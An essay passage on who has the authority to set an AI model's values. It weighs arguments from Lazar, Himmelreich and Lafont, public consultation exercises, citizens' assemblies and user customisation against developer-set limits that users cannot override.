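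In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2024), the philosopher Seth Lazar treats the question of who may impose principles as separate from whether those principles are fair. On his view, people who use computer systems to exercise power over others must have good aims, use the power in the right way, and be the right people to hold it. Because members of the community must be able to find out whether these conditions are met, he argues, the powerful have a duty to explain themselves to the public as well as to individuals who complain.

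Lazar offers the best case for publishing a model's values. Anthropic's constitution and the reasons in it let people who will never use Claude judge what the company is doing. An explanation helps the public check whether a company has authority, but doesn't give it any. Even an admirable document could make it easier to see that nobody had authorised the developer to choose the model's values.

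Another philosopher, Johannes Himmelreich, doubts that public participation is the answer. In *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2023) he argues that most decisions about AI don't need democratic approval, and that new panels duplicate the institutions governments already have for regulating companies. Participation also takes time and money, so it favours people who have both, and a panel concentrating on one system may overlook more important problems elsewhere. He would rather make the agencies that regulate AI more democratic.

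Much of this is convincing. Readers don't vote on a newspaper's editorial line, and a small company that makes a chatbot for Catholic schools doesn't owe atheists a say in its values. A thousand people ranking answers online is a poor replacement for a competent regulator. But the newspaper comparison gets weaker as a model gains users and those users have fewer alternatives, and few regulators have the job of deciding how a general-purpose chatbot should handle moral disagreement. Many people would be alarmed if a government took on that job, since it could use the power to shape what citizens hear. Until somebody finds a suitable institution, the choice is usually between a company that consults and one that doesn't, and Himmelreich's argument gives companies little reason not to consult.

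### Could a sample decide?

A random sample of a thousand people can estimate the share of a population that holds an opinion to within about 3 percentage points. A company needs a reason to ignore information that good. But accuracy doesn't entitle the sample to give permission on everyone else's behalf. The rest of the public didn't choose these thousand people and can't replace them.

In *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), the political philosopher Cristina Lafont raises a further difficulty with deliberative panels. If discussion changes the members' minds, they no longer think like the people they were chosen to resemble, and everyone else would have to defer to conclusions they haven't reached themselves.

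In 2004, for example, British Columbia brought together 160 randomly chosen citizens, who spent most of a year studying voting systems and recommended a new one by 146 votes to 7. In a 2005 referendum, 57.7% of voters supported the change, just short of the 60% needed. At a second referendum in 2009, support fell to 39%. Although the assembly had worked carefully, its near-unanimity was a poor guide to what the electorate would accept.

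The assembly had a clear role because an elected government had created it and promised a referendum on its proposal. Similarly, twelve jurors can decide a case because the law authorizes them to. So a sample of people can decide a question when a body with the right to decide it hands it over to them.

An AI company could hand over its own power in the same way, by promising in advance to train on whatever lawful recommendations an assembly made. That would give the assembly real control, which neither of the thousand-person exercises did, since Anthropic used the public's constitution only for an experimental model and OpenAI's staff made the final decisions. The assembly would still have no more right to decide than the company had, and it would need separate representation for groups with conflicting interests, as the Supreme Court required in the asbestos case. But people who disliked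 the result could no longer complain that the company had just chosen the values it preferred.

### Letting users choose

If people can't agree on one set of values for an AI system, each user might choose their own. OpenAI already offers different personalities for ChatGPT, and suggests that it might one day have several defaults reflecting different value systems. This is clearly the best answer to many disagreements. A developer doesn't need a vote on swearing, or on whether a model should discuss grief in religious terms, if users can decide for themselves.

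Even the dying man gets the conversation he wants if he can ask the chatbot for plain legal information. His daughters' views then matter less because the decision is his.

But most people leave settings unchanged, as the research on defaults showed, so the company's choice still governs most conversations. OpenAI writes that "the defaults of a model are powerful". Customisation also gives control only to the person typing. A landlord can set a model to write harsh letters, but the tenants who receive them can't change its settings. A campaigner may want a model that helps mislead voters, who would want one that doesn't.

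A developer therefore has to set limits that no user can remove, and these are often the rules that people most want a say in. Under Microsoft's draft, the code takes priority over users' preferences, and neither users nor businesses building on Microsoft's models can override the red lines. OpenAI also ranks its rules, with its own platform-level rules at the top. It says that public input is valuable at every level, but that it is less likely to adopt proposed changes to higher-level rules.
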